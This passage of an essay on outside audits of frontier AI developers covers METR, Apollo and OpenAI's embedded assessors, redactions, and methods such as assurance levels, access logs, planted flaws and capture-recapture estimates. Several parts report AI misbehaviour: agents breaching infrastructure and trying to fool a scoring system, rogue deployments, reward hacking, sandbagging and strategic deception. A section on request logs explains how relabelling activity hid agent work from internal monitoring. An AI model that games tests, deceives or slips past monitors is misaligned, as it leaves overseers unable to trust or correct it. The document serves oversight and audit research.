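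Buck Shlegeris, who runs Greenblatt's organisation, Redwood Research, told the Indian Express that the investigation covered only a small part of what happened, and "arguably not even the most important parts". He thinks the later breach of OpenAI's infrastructure probably matters more for judging how severe the incident was and whether OpenAI is fixing the problem. In the same article, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute denies that trade secrets justify such limits, because outsiders can get access to nuclear and aircraft systems whose makers also have intellectual property to protect.

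Wijk and colleagues are much more positive. They write that the exercise "sets an excellent precedent" for outside investigations, and they thank OpenAI for sharing over a thousand unredacted transcripts while its own inquiry was still going on. The results support their view that the access was valuable. For example, the investigation showed that the agents already had a way to produce the answers to their test and attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how to fool the scoring system. Platformer had believed that they were trying to steal the answers.

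The critics nevertheless have the better argument about scope. The findings about one week are valuable, but they don't explain why outsiders could not examine the next week, when the agents gained control of more of OpenAI's systems. The investigators themselves reported most of the limits that the critics object to, so a team that had disclosed less might have attracted less criticism.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the work, and it allowed only 30 word-for-word excerpts from the agents' reasoning. METR states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the redactions removed nothing important to the conclusions. In a footnote, the investigators write that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and negotiating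 redactions. They stand by their conclusions on the seven questions, but this concern gives readers a reason to discount their praise for the terms.

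## What do outside reviews of AI developers disclose about scope and access?

METR describes similar pressure in its *Frontier Risk Report* on four developers. It writes that it depends on good working relationships with the companies. This dependence affected the design of the exercise and many smaller decisions, such as which redactions METR resisted. METR also publishes the terms it accepts, so readers can compare engagements.

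| | Review of Anthropic's first sabotage report | Frontier Risk Report | Assessment of AI research at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 pose little risk of sabotage | Whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could run without permission | How much faster Anthropic's models are improving, and how much of this is due to AI |
| Effort | 20 August to 28 October 2025; one interview to check the company's answers | 16 February to 16 March 2026 | 12 August to 29 October 2026; about 15 interviews |
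| Access | Unredacted drafts, sample test data, written and spoken answers | Each company's most capable internal models and other non-public information | Test scores of internal models, research and computing data, staff surveys |
| Who could redact | Anthropic | Each company, for its own information | Anthropic |
| Gaps that METR reported | It could not directly verify Anthropic's computing estimates | Any company could have left without public notice | Sensitive interview topics; a few items that Anthropic withheld |

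As in the DSA audits, the dates don't show how many person-days the work took. METR says only that a small team began the ten-week 2025 review.

### Four companies and a silent exit

For the *Frontier Risk Report*, the companies let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI. METR examined whether AI agents could start a *rogue deployment*, a group of agents running without any person's knowledge or permission. It concluded that in February and March 2026 agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, but could not have made them highly robust against security and monitoring.

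METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which of their non-public information METR could use in its public report. They received a draft of the public report a week before publication but had no right to approve it. METR calls this a meaningful improvement because companies had previously required it to submit certain reports for approval. OpenAI, however, still had to approve the summary of GPT-5.6 Sol's evaluation that METR published on 26 June 2026. Readers of such a summary can't rule out that the developer would have blocked a less favorable one.

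The pilot also let any company leave, for any reason and without public notice, until it approved the use of its non-public information. Because the private reports came first, a company could read METR's findings about it and then leave. If six companies had begun and the two with the weakest monitoring had left at this point, the public report could still be accurate about the other four, but its reassuring conclusion about robustness might be wrong for the two that left. Readers of the real report know that four companies stayed, but not whether others began. Publishing the number that began would help, though with so few frontier developers it might reveal who had left.

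METR's redaction statement also allows for more missing material than a reader might expect, because METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR admits that this judgement was subjective. Companies removed some interesting details that supported key claims, and METR did not qualify its statement to reflect this. METR's test is narrower than an accountant's test of materiality, because a detail that made no difference to METR might still have changed a more sceptical reader's mind.

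METR also sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on its core assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. The report therefore doesn't reliably show which of the four is safest.

### How METR judged Anthropic's redactions

Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the planned redactions to Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assesses the redactions on four criteria: their nature and extent, whether the stated reasons for them are sound, whether they reasonably balance the company's interests with the public's, and whether they are material to any of METR's substantive disagreements with the report.

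Anthropic had removed fairly little, mainly technical details about training, the differences between its models and the state of its internal research. METR accepted the risk of misuse and commercial sensitivity as reasons for the redactions. It also confirmed that Anthropic had marked each redaction where it occurred, which assures readers that the rest of the text is complete.

METR found two of the redactions material to its assessment. One concerned *effective compute*, an estimate of how much computation a model would have needed if training methods had stayed the same. The other concerned the differences between Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. METR agreed that Anthropic should keep the details secret but recommended summarising them, and the final report discloses that METR received this information. METR could not directly verify the effective compute estimates, so readers who rely on its assessment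 are also relying on Anthropic's estimates.

The published review also contains less criticism than METR originally made. An earlier version listed 17 minor and six significant issues, while the final one lists nine minor and three significant ones, because Anthropic had fixed many of the problems in the risk report by then. Anyone who counts only the issues in the final version will therefore underestimate how much the review found, though METR gives the earlier numbers in a footnote.

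Anthropic also checked METR's text under a non-disclosure agreement before publication and made no changes. OpenAI had more influence on the Hugging Face report, where METR edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback.

For the next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, METR made revisions easier to follow. It reviewed the versions of 11 February and 3 March 2026 and published both reviews, each with an appendix on how they differ (METR, 2026). The later one, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), again drew on an unredacted copy. In it, METR found the evidence generally clear but wanted more analysis in some places.

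A developer can also withhold a lot of evidence without redacting anything. In May 2026, METR reviewed the section of Anthropic's February Risk Report on risks from automated AI research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic had not asked for comments on any specific redactions. Yet the section relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests, monitoring for signs of faster progress, and a staff survey that the report only summarised. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave this material out. A statement about redactions may therefore cover only text that somebody wrote and then removed, and not evidence that the developer never included in the draft.

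Despite the missing evidence, METR (2026) found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of the survey's sample size, question framing and coarse answer options.

In October and November 2026, METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August Risk Report, one on misalignment in high-stakes settings and one on automated research. Neither section is about the 11 months without a biological weapons filter, but someone told only that METR reviewed the August report might assume that it also checked Anthropic's account of that period.

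### The November 2026 assessment of AI research at Anthropic

METR went much further into Anthropic for its assessment of how far AI is accelerating AI research there, published on 5 November 2026. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* puts the length of the work at about 11 weeks. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's account of its access. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones.)

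METR saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power, internal surveys and data on how much code staff produced. Two Anthropic researchers met with METR frequently. The interviews had an agreed scope that was wide but excluded particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic withheld relevant information in a few cases. Anthropic also redacted the detailed description of what METR could see, so this list is a summary.

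The full report was about 100 pages. Anthropic could redact any non-public information in it, and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its general conclusions. According to uncutnews.ch's German version, *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR warned that it could hardly describe some redactions without revealing what it had to keep secret.

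The redactions weaken some conclusions more than others. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Readers can compare this estimate with the public finding that scores on Anthropic's combined index of test results have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

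Readers have much less to go on for METR's finding that it saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. This is a kind of clean result, so its value depends on how likely METR was to recognise a bottleneck if there was one. METR's understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detail, and it says it is not confident in its current view. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis.

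He thinks METR implies that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. METR's own description is more cautious. In the version on uncutnews.ch, it writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. METR also concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

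Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that METR is worried about. The safety argument is serious, but it justifies much the same cuts as the commercial one, so outsiders can't tell which was the reason for any particular redaction. Mowshowitz supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic and read the full report, which would at least let someone outside the original arrangement see the evidence.

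Anthropic redacted far more than it had in 2025, but it had also shown METR far more, so the increase doesn't mean it had become more secretive. The amount redacted is hard to interpret without a description of the auditors' access, because a developer can keep redactions to a minimum by giving auditors nothing sensitive to write about.

### Four assessors inside OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations whose staff would become *embedded assessors*, working with some of the company's internal systems for longer than a typical pre-release test. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's list of what the assessors may receive, depending on the assessment. The list includes source code, training data, monitoring systems, conversations with researchers, and *checkpoints*, which are copies of a model saved during training.

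| Assessor | Scope | Access | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | Agreed claims, models and periods; authorised staff |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring its attempts | Checkpoints, records of the model's attempts, monitoring records | One training run; the scope of a second assessment, on monitoring, is not yet agreed |
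| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents | No public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months. If everyone works full time, that comes to roughly 500 person-days, more than 25 times what the three Hugging Face investigators spent on site. Transluce has six weeks, and OpenAI and Transluce plan a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027.

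The assessments are deep, but of the ten safety areas they cover only model behaviour and part of internal use and monitoring. Mowshowitz points out that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Transluce's follow-up would come closer to doing so, because it should include information on how test results affect model release decisions. OpenAI presents the programme as support for its commitments under the White House accord. But the accord also calls for an outside check on how companies monitor cyber, biological and chemical risks, and the announced scopes don't include one, unless METR's second assessment covers it.

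Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their safeguards, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. This fits OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), which describes third-party assessments as evaluations that confirm safety claims or provide more evidence about them. The claims make it clear what Apollo is looking for, but a problem outside them could go unnoticed, as Anthropic's contractor platforms did. METR has more freedom because it can choose what to look for within the selected training run.

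### Apollo's terms on gaps and redactions

Apollo will publish two reports, one on the incentives that training creates and one on tests, internal use and detectability. Apollo will list in each report the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may withhold information because of technical feasibility, security or intellectual property, but UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI agreed not to conceal data merely because they might be unfavourable.

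The rule on redactions is similar. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. This improves on the redaction statement in METR's pilot, which covered only the effect on METR's own conclusions. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) notes that readers may still have little evidence to check.

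The ban on hiding unfavourable findings will be hard to enforce. Such findings about an unreleased model will usually also contain confidential information, so OpenAI will often have a permitted reason to redact a finding it also wants to hide. Apollo's right to describe the effect of a redaction is probably the more useful protection, because Apollo can use it without proving why OpenAI made the redaction.

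Apollo Research has shown that it is willing to withhold a conclusion. Its *Scheming research* has 16 entries on models it has evaluated since August 2024. For Claude Opus 4.6, the text under "Key findings" is that Apollo declined to provide any formal assessment. The list includes no reason, whereas an accountant who disclaims an opinion must explain why in the same report.

The list gives more detail about which version of a model Apollo tested. For example, Apollo found more strategic deception in Claude Opus 4 than in any other frontier model it had studied, but it had tested an early snapshot. Readers need that detail to judge whether the result applies to the model Anthropic released.

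### The promise of "employee-like access"

In September 2026, after a similar pledge by Anthropic, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. The terms announced in November are much more restrictive, which disappointed many safety researchers.

In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem to have permission to talk to employees and that none can read Slack, where staff discuss their work. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

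Von Arx argues that employees help outsiders notice what they are missing. An assessor can ask for a document only if they suspect it exists, and a casual remark from an engineer may be the first hint. Such hints were easier to get during METR's 2025 review because Anthropic asked for volunteers on its Slack, and METR could then contact them and other employees privately.

According to Mowshowitz, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also criticized the structure, which they think makes it easy for the company to hide what it wants to hide. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. Balesni asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's promise, and nobody had a good answer. This account is first-hand, though former employees may hold a grudge. Mowshowitz worries that the firings, ostensibly over information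 shared in an outside safety collaboration, could discourage other staff from speaking to assessors.

OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on frontier assurance, said the assessors are getting deep access to the tools and models that matter most for assessing key safety claims.

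This explains why access may improve, but it doesn't address the complaint. An ordinary employee can message a colleague without asking the company first. Mother Jones cites METR's view that outside experimenters should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to its announcement that METR's assessment is narrower than METR had proposed. The programme is still a large improvement on SecureBio's four days with Astra. Mowshowitz welcomes it as a first step but rejects the idea that it keeps Altman's promise.

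METR's November assessment is separate from Anthropic's own embedded evaluators. McCandlish says in the statement in ETV Bharat that the assessment began well before the company committed to embedding evaluators. The assessment therefore can't show whether Anthropic's evaluators will have the same access as an employee.

### What the auditors depend on

Auditors may also be lenient with a developer because they depend on it. METR is funded by donations and does not accept payment for its evaluations, according to NDTV, but the companies give it free access and tokens, which it also uses for research and engineering. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it could presumably buy tokens if a company stopped supplying them, but it could not buy access to unreleased models or internal data. The admissions in its pilot report suggest that this dependence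 influences its decisions.

Goodfire's researchers, by contrast, will use the company's own platform to help OpenAI monitor training and correct unwanted behaviour, and Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. The work could make OpenAI's models safer, but it counts as an independent check only if Goodfire publishes conclusions that OpenAI can't control.

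Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI can also approve the individual members of the assessors' teams. A company has to vet people before it lets them handle its secrets, but if it can reject them without publishing its reasons, it could also keep out a persistent critic.

### What an attestation adds

Auditors need to know some things that are almost impossible to discover from outside. Near the start of the 2025 review, METR therefore gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions it expected to rely on and asked whether the company could confirm each one. One assumption was that Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would silently reduce certain dangerous abilities. Another was that METR's access was good enough to get roughly the best performance Anthropic had seen internally.

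Many of the items concerned only what the company knew or had observed. A developer that has never looked for sandbagging can honestly confirm that it has never seen a model do it. METR anticipated this problem, and the item on sandbagging included the claim that Anthropic had run monitoring that should have detected the behaviour. An auditor can question how likely that monitoring was to detect it.

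Anthropic completed the checklist. METR published its own questions but could not publish the answers, so readers don't know which assumptions Anthropic confirmed.

Anthropic had to correct at least one of its answers. It first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure can teach a model to leave bad intentions out of its written reasoning, which makes the reasoning less useful for monitoring. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its risk report. The attestation had given METR a precise claim to ask about, but the mistake would probably have stayed in the report if METR had accepted that claim without follow-up.

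METR also tried to check the answers with employees who had not seen them. By the time it published, it had managed to interview one, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. If one in five relevant employees knew something that contradicted an answer, one interview would have a 20% chance of reaching such a person, and ten would have an almost 90% chance. METR had also asked Anthropic to let its staff read the answers, which would let many more people catch mistakes, provided they felt free to report them.

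Under Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose that and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI may decline because the employee was wrong, because the information is secret, or because it is true and embarrassing. A refusal is easier to interpret if Apollo also publishes how many attestations it requested, since one refusal in 50 requests is much less suspicious than one in two.

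Apollo will still need to test any attestation that OpenAI does give. For example, if OpenAI attested that its monitors had recorded no attempt by a model to subvert safeguards, Apollo would have to rule out a monitoring gap like the one on Anthropic's contractor platforms.

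## How can audit coverage be reported so that readers can rely on it?

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI provides for a list of the questions Apollo could not assess, so Apollo will produce one. Other auditors may negotiate weaker terms or not think to include such a list. Several organisations have published templates that any auditor can follow, but these mostly improve how auditors describe the work they did. Readers need other methods to find out what an audit left out and how likely it was to find a problem. Many of these methods are familiar to accountants, ecologists and software testers.

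### What the templates require

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a form with six headings: who the auditors are, what they evaluated, how they did it, what access and resources they had, how they were selected and paid, and who reviewed the work. The auditors also state their assumptions, the reasons for their choices and the limitations of their work. One useful entry states when the findings expire, for example when the developer trains the model further.

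To see what existing reports leave out, they scored 20 reports on advanced models from 2023 to 2025. Under each heading, a report got 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for comprehensive information. The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators tested and 1.15 for how they tested it, but only 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for selection and payment. Thirteen reports had nothing on access, and 17 had nothing on selection and payment.

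Many of the 20 were developers' reports on their own models, where the choice of auditor may not have come up. But the seven from outside evaluators such as Apollo and METR disclosed little more. Three gave some information on access, and none explained how the evaluator was selected or paid.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) gives much more detail on a narrower subject, with 28 criteria for reporting benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks) on chemical and biological weapons. A report should give the exact model version, the safeguards that were active, the scoring method and, where possible, how well people did on the same test. It should also state which results would rule a dangerous ability in or out, how long the developer had to interpret the results before release, and whether anyone notable disagreed with the interpretation.

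Such details can change what a score means. For its o3 model, OpenAI turned a published multiple-choice test into open-ended questions. This made the test harder and more realistic, but a reader who doesn't know about the change can't sensibly compare the score with earlier ones. The criteria can also be used to grade reports, and *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applies them to three model reports published before the standard.

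AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for the relationship between evaluator and developer, addresses independence, access and transparency, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025). Brundage and colleagues write that it covers disclosure of the evaluator's identity, the scope of the evaluation, the limits on access and any constraints on publication. Evaluators must also disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer, and their pay may not depend on the results. They choose their own methods and criteria for success instead of merely confirming the developer's.

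In July 2026, government bodies from nine countries and the EU completed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, a joint guide for outside evaluators. It tells evaluators to define what they are measuring, acknowledge what they exclude, report the uncertainty in their results and keep full logs of the model's inputs and outputs. It also tells them to refine their prompts on one set of questions and report results from another set they haven't looked at, because otherwise they may measure how well they tuned the prompts to particular questions. The guide covers only automated tests, mostly of what models can do. It excludes attacks on safeguards, tests of how models tend to behave, and the interpretation of results.

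OpenAI's May 2026 guidance calls for six things: the claim under test, the content of the test, the exact system, the budget, the methods used to draw out the model's abilities, and the checks on whether the result is valid. The validity checks can matter a great deal. METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take a human. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours, but human reviewers found that some of the successes came from exploiting flaws in the tests. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

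OpenAI's six items don't include the access a developer refused to give or the areas nobody tested. STREAM covers only how to report a test. The international guide helps evaluators choose tests that suit their objectives, but evaluators set those objectives themselves. An auditor could follow all three and still leave eight of the ten safety areas unexamined.

### AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how much confidence an audit supports. The dates in the last column are their estimates from January 2026.

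| Level | Duration | Access | Confidence | What it could still miss | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of a model; some internal information | Some confidence about one system, relying heavily on the company's statements | Abilities that are hard to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | Already |
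| AAL-2, moderate | Months, at least | Grey-box access; extensive documents; interviews across several departments | Moderate confidence, based mainly on the auditor's own evidence | Problems outside the samples; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; authority to examine anything | The conclusion is very likely true | Extremely sophisticated deception | Possibly early 2027 |
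| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Adds tamper-evident records, hardware checks and short-notice inspections | The conclusion holds even if a well-funded company tries to cheat | Entirely new ways of evading detection | Possibly late 2027 |

Only AAL-1 was feasible when the paper came out. AAL-2 still needed standard methods and better ways to protect trade secrets, and the dates for the two highest levels depended on large investments beginning soon. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They estimate that an AAL-2 audit might cost $1 million or more.

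A single assurance level for a whole company could mislead readers. Apollo spent four months inside OpenAI with access to training data and monitoring systems, which comes close to AAL-2 for some questions about model behaviour. But AAL-2 is also supposed to cover the company's practices more broadly, and Apollo's four claims don't. An auditor could avoid this by giving a level for each safety area, for example AAL-2 for model behaviour and "not examined" for security.

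### A list of areas that the developer didn't write

The level shows how deep an audit went, but coverage also depends on the list of things the audit could have examined. A developer that writes this list can raise coverage by shortening it. For example, the hypothetical two-day team covered 100% of its agreed scope but only two of the ten safety areas.

A regulator, a standards body or a group of auditors could set the list instead, and publish it before the audit begins. Every developer's coverage would then have the same denominator, much as the DSA gives every large platform the same legal duties. The auditor could also publish its questions and methods in advance. This practice, known as *preregistration*, prevents an auditor from waiting to see the results before deciding which tests count.

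The list has to allow some changes, because auditors discover some important problems only during the work. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to adjust the scope as they go. A simple rule would be that the auditor may add areas but not delete them. If the auditor drops security halfway through, the report would still list it, marked "not examined".

For each area on the list, the auditor also needs an inventory of the models, products and platforms where problems in that area could arise. Even a good list of areas would not have revealed the missing filters on Anthropic's contractor platforms, since biological misuse was on the list. The report should state who drew up the inventory and how the auditor checked it, for example by comparing it with records of computing power.

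### A log of requests and refusals

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the contract include a process for requesting more access during an audit. The developer would either grant each request or give the evaluator a specific reason for refusing.

Auditors need such a process because they can't predict everything they will want to see. A METR employee who spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring found that the monitors covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, the company's coding tool. Changing a single setting altered the label and removed an agent's work from monitoring. METR wrote that some of the weaknesses found in the exercise would have been "highly non-obvious" to someone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems. An auditor would probably not have known on the first day to ask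 how the labels worked.

If the auditor publishes the requests and the reasons for refusal, readers can use them too. A log from the hypothetical five-week team might look like this.

| Day | Request | Answer | Reason given | Effect on the audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A model version that doesn't refuse | Granted on day 4 | – | Misuse tests started two days late |
| 6 | Monitoring logs for the past 90 days | Refused | Staff privacy | Monitoring not examined |
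| 9 | The same logs with names removed | Refused | No staff available to prepare them | Monitoring not examined |
| 12 | 100 alerts, chosen at random, to read on site | No answer by day 25 | – | Monitoring not examined |

If a report gave only "privacy" as the reason for the refusal, the refusal would look more reasonable than it was. The team offered to do without the names, and then to read only 100 alerts on the developer's premises, but still got no access. Brundage and colleagues think auditors should draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification, and that there should be a fair procedure for settling disagreements.

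A log of requests can still mislead readers. An auditor who expects a refusal may not ask, and a developer can discourage a request informally. Trivial requests can also easily inflate a total such as "95% of requests granted". The auditor should therefore list the important requests individually and add what it would have examined if it had been free to choose. OpenAI did a small version of this when it acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader assessment than the one they agreed on.

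### Labels for results

A reader should be able to see at a glance what happened in each area. Four labels are enough for most cases:

- **Clean:** the auditor examined the area to a standard fixed beforehand and found no serious problem.
- **Problem found:** the auditor found at least one serious problem.
- **Inconclusive:** the auditor gathered evidence, but it doesn't settle the question.
- **Not examined, with reason:** the auditor gathered no evidence of its own, because of refused access, lack of time or skill, lack of a method, or a decision to leave the area out.

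Auditors will be most tempted to write "clean" when they should write "inconclusive". Accountants face a similar temptation, which is why the rules on qualified opinions prescribe the wording. An AI auditor can guard against this temptation by stating in advance what would count as clean. STREAM doesn't require this, but reports that follow it should state whether the conditions that would prove their conclusions wrong were registered beforehand. For example, the auditor might call cyber misuse clean only if the model fails every practice attack and increasing the budget no longer improves its performance. If the model fails every attack but is still getting closer to succeeding when the budget runs out, the result is inconclusive.

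If the developer has a result removed before publication, none of the four labels is accurate. The report should state "examined, result withheld" and give the reason for the removal.

A label should also cover only what the auditor looked at. If the auditor tested the flagship model but not the version for business customers, the report needs a separate line for each.

### Samples that the auditor draws

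Auditors rarely have time to read everything, so coverage within an area depends on who chooses the sample. Suppose a developer made 400 decisions last year about releases and exceptions to its safety rules. If the developer picks 60 well-documented ones to hand over, the auditor learns almost nothing about the other 340. The developer should instead give the auditor a numbered list of all 400, and the auditor should then pick 60 at random.

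If 20 of the 400 decisions broke the rules, a random sample of 60 has about a 96% chance of including at least one of them. If only one decision broke the rules, the chance is 15%. A random sample is therefore good at revealing frequent violations but poor at finding a single disastrous one. A sensible auditor would read every decision about the most dangerous models and draw the random sample from the rest.

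Brundage and colleagues recommend randomly sampling logs as one safeguard against a company that withholds or cherry-picks information. The Hugging Face investigators used a random sample of messages to measure how much of the activity their transcripts captured. Both uses require a complete list to sample from, and no sample can include a decision that the developer never recorded.

The auditor can also choose the timing at random. Charnock and colleagues point out that inspectors of nuclear sites, drug factories and British restaurants already make unannounced visits. A developer that knows the date can tidy its documents and influence what its staff do that week. But auditors need vetted staff, working accounts and secure laptops before they can see anything sensitive, so an unannounced audit is difficult unless the developer has arranged these in advance. It also adds little when the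 auditor is examining things that a company can't easily change in a week.

### Planted problems

Unlike these methods, planting known flaws measures the detection probability. Software testers have long used this technique, which they call *error seeding*. Someone outside the audit team hides the flaws and keeps the list sealed until the team has finished.

Suppose the team finds 14 of 20 planted flaws. Its estimated detection probability is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 88%. A reader who started with a 20% probability of a serious flaw would lower it to about 7% after a clean result, or to between about 3% and 12% across the interval.

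The planted flaws also help estimate how many real ones remain. If the same team finds 70% of flaws and has found seven real ones, the developer probably has about ten, so the team missed about three.

The kind of flaw to plant depends on the area. For internal monitoring, an employee could stage harmless violations. For model behaviour, the auditors could search models trained to contain hidden flaws, as they do in auditing games. For governance, someone could remove a required approval from a few records in a test archive. Whoever plants the flaws must keep them away from live systems where they could do harm and be able to remove every one.

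Real flaws may be harder to find than planted ones, which would make detection probabilities measured on planted flaws too high. Anthropic's overt saboteurs, for example, were much easier to identify than the models in the sandbagging game, so a probability measured on the saboteurs would have been far too high for sandbagging.

A model with a known flaw can also expose weak tests. Charnock and colleagues describe a version of Claude, called Hacker-Opus, that had learned to seek rewards in training. It was strongly inclined to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack, but Anthropic's automated alignment tests did not detect severe misalignment in it. Clean results on other models would not have revealed this weakness in the tests.

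The developer has an incentive to plant flaws that are easy to find, and outsiders may not know its systems well enough to plant realistic ones. A second auditor could design the flaws and have one of the developer's engineers install them in confidence. The report should then describe the kinds of flaw planted, so that readers can judge how closely these resemble the flaws they care about.

### Two teams and what both missed

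Two audit teams that search the same systems separately can estimate the total number of problems with a method ecologists use to count the fish in a lake. Ecologists catch some fish, mark them and put them back, and later make a second catch. If half of the fish in the second catch have marks, the first catch probably contained about half of the fish in the lake. Similarly, if half of the problems the second team finds are on the first team's list, the first team probably found about half of all the problems.

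Suppose team A finds 20 problems and team B finds 15, and 10 problems appear on both lists. Team B found 10 of team A's 20, so it seems to find about half of what is there. If its 15 problems are half of the total, there are about 30 in all:

total ≈ (20 × 15) / 10 = 30

Together, the teams found 25 different problems (20 + 15 − 10), so about five escaped both.

With numbers this small, chance can noticeably change the estimate. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval of roughly 23 to 36 problems, but the total can't be lower than 25 because the teams have already found that many. If the lists had shared eight problems instead of ten, the estimate would have been between 37 and 38.

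The interval allows only for luck. The estimate also depends on several assumptions:

- The teams work independently. They don't exchange notes or get the same hints from the developer.
- For each team, every problem is equally easy to find.
- The developer neither fixes old problems nor creates new ones between the two searches.
- Both lists contain only real problems, and somebody can tell when two entries describe the same one.

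The least realistic assumption is that all problems are equally hard to find. Suppose the developer has ten obvious problems, which both teams are certain to find, and 100 well-hidden ones. Team A finds ten of the hidden problems and team B finds five. If they find these at random, there is a 58% chance that no hidden problem appears on both lists. Team A would then report 20 problems and team B 15, with 10 in common, as before. They would estimate a total of 30, when the true number is 110.

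It is therefore usually safer to treat the estimate as a minimum. The main exception is when the teams look in different places. If team A concentrates on code and team B on interviews, they will find few of the same problems, and the estimate will be too high. If they find none in common, the formula divides by zero and gives no estimate.

AI agents make independence harder. Two teams that have never met may use the same model to read transcripts, and they will then tend to miss the same things. At AAL-4, Brundage and colleagues require several independently selected teams with no shared dependencies, and in audits that use AI, the models should count as dependencies. The method also ignores severity, so the five missed problems could all be spelling mistakes in a policy, or they could include a way to steal the model.

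When both teams find nothing, there is no overlap to measure. Then planted problems are the better choice, because they work even if the area is clean.

### An example report

The following report describes an invented audit. Six people worked for ten weeks, or 300 person-days, and spent 20 of those person-days arranging access and writing. A standards body had set the ten areas beforehand.

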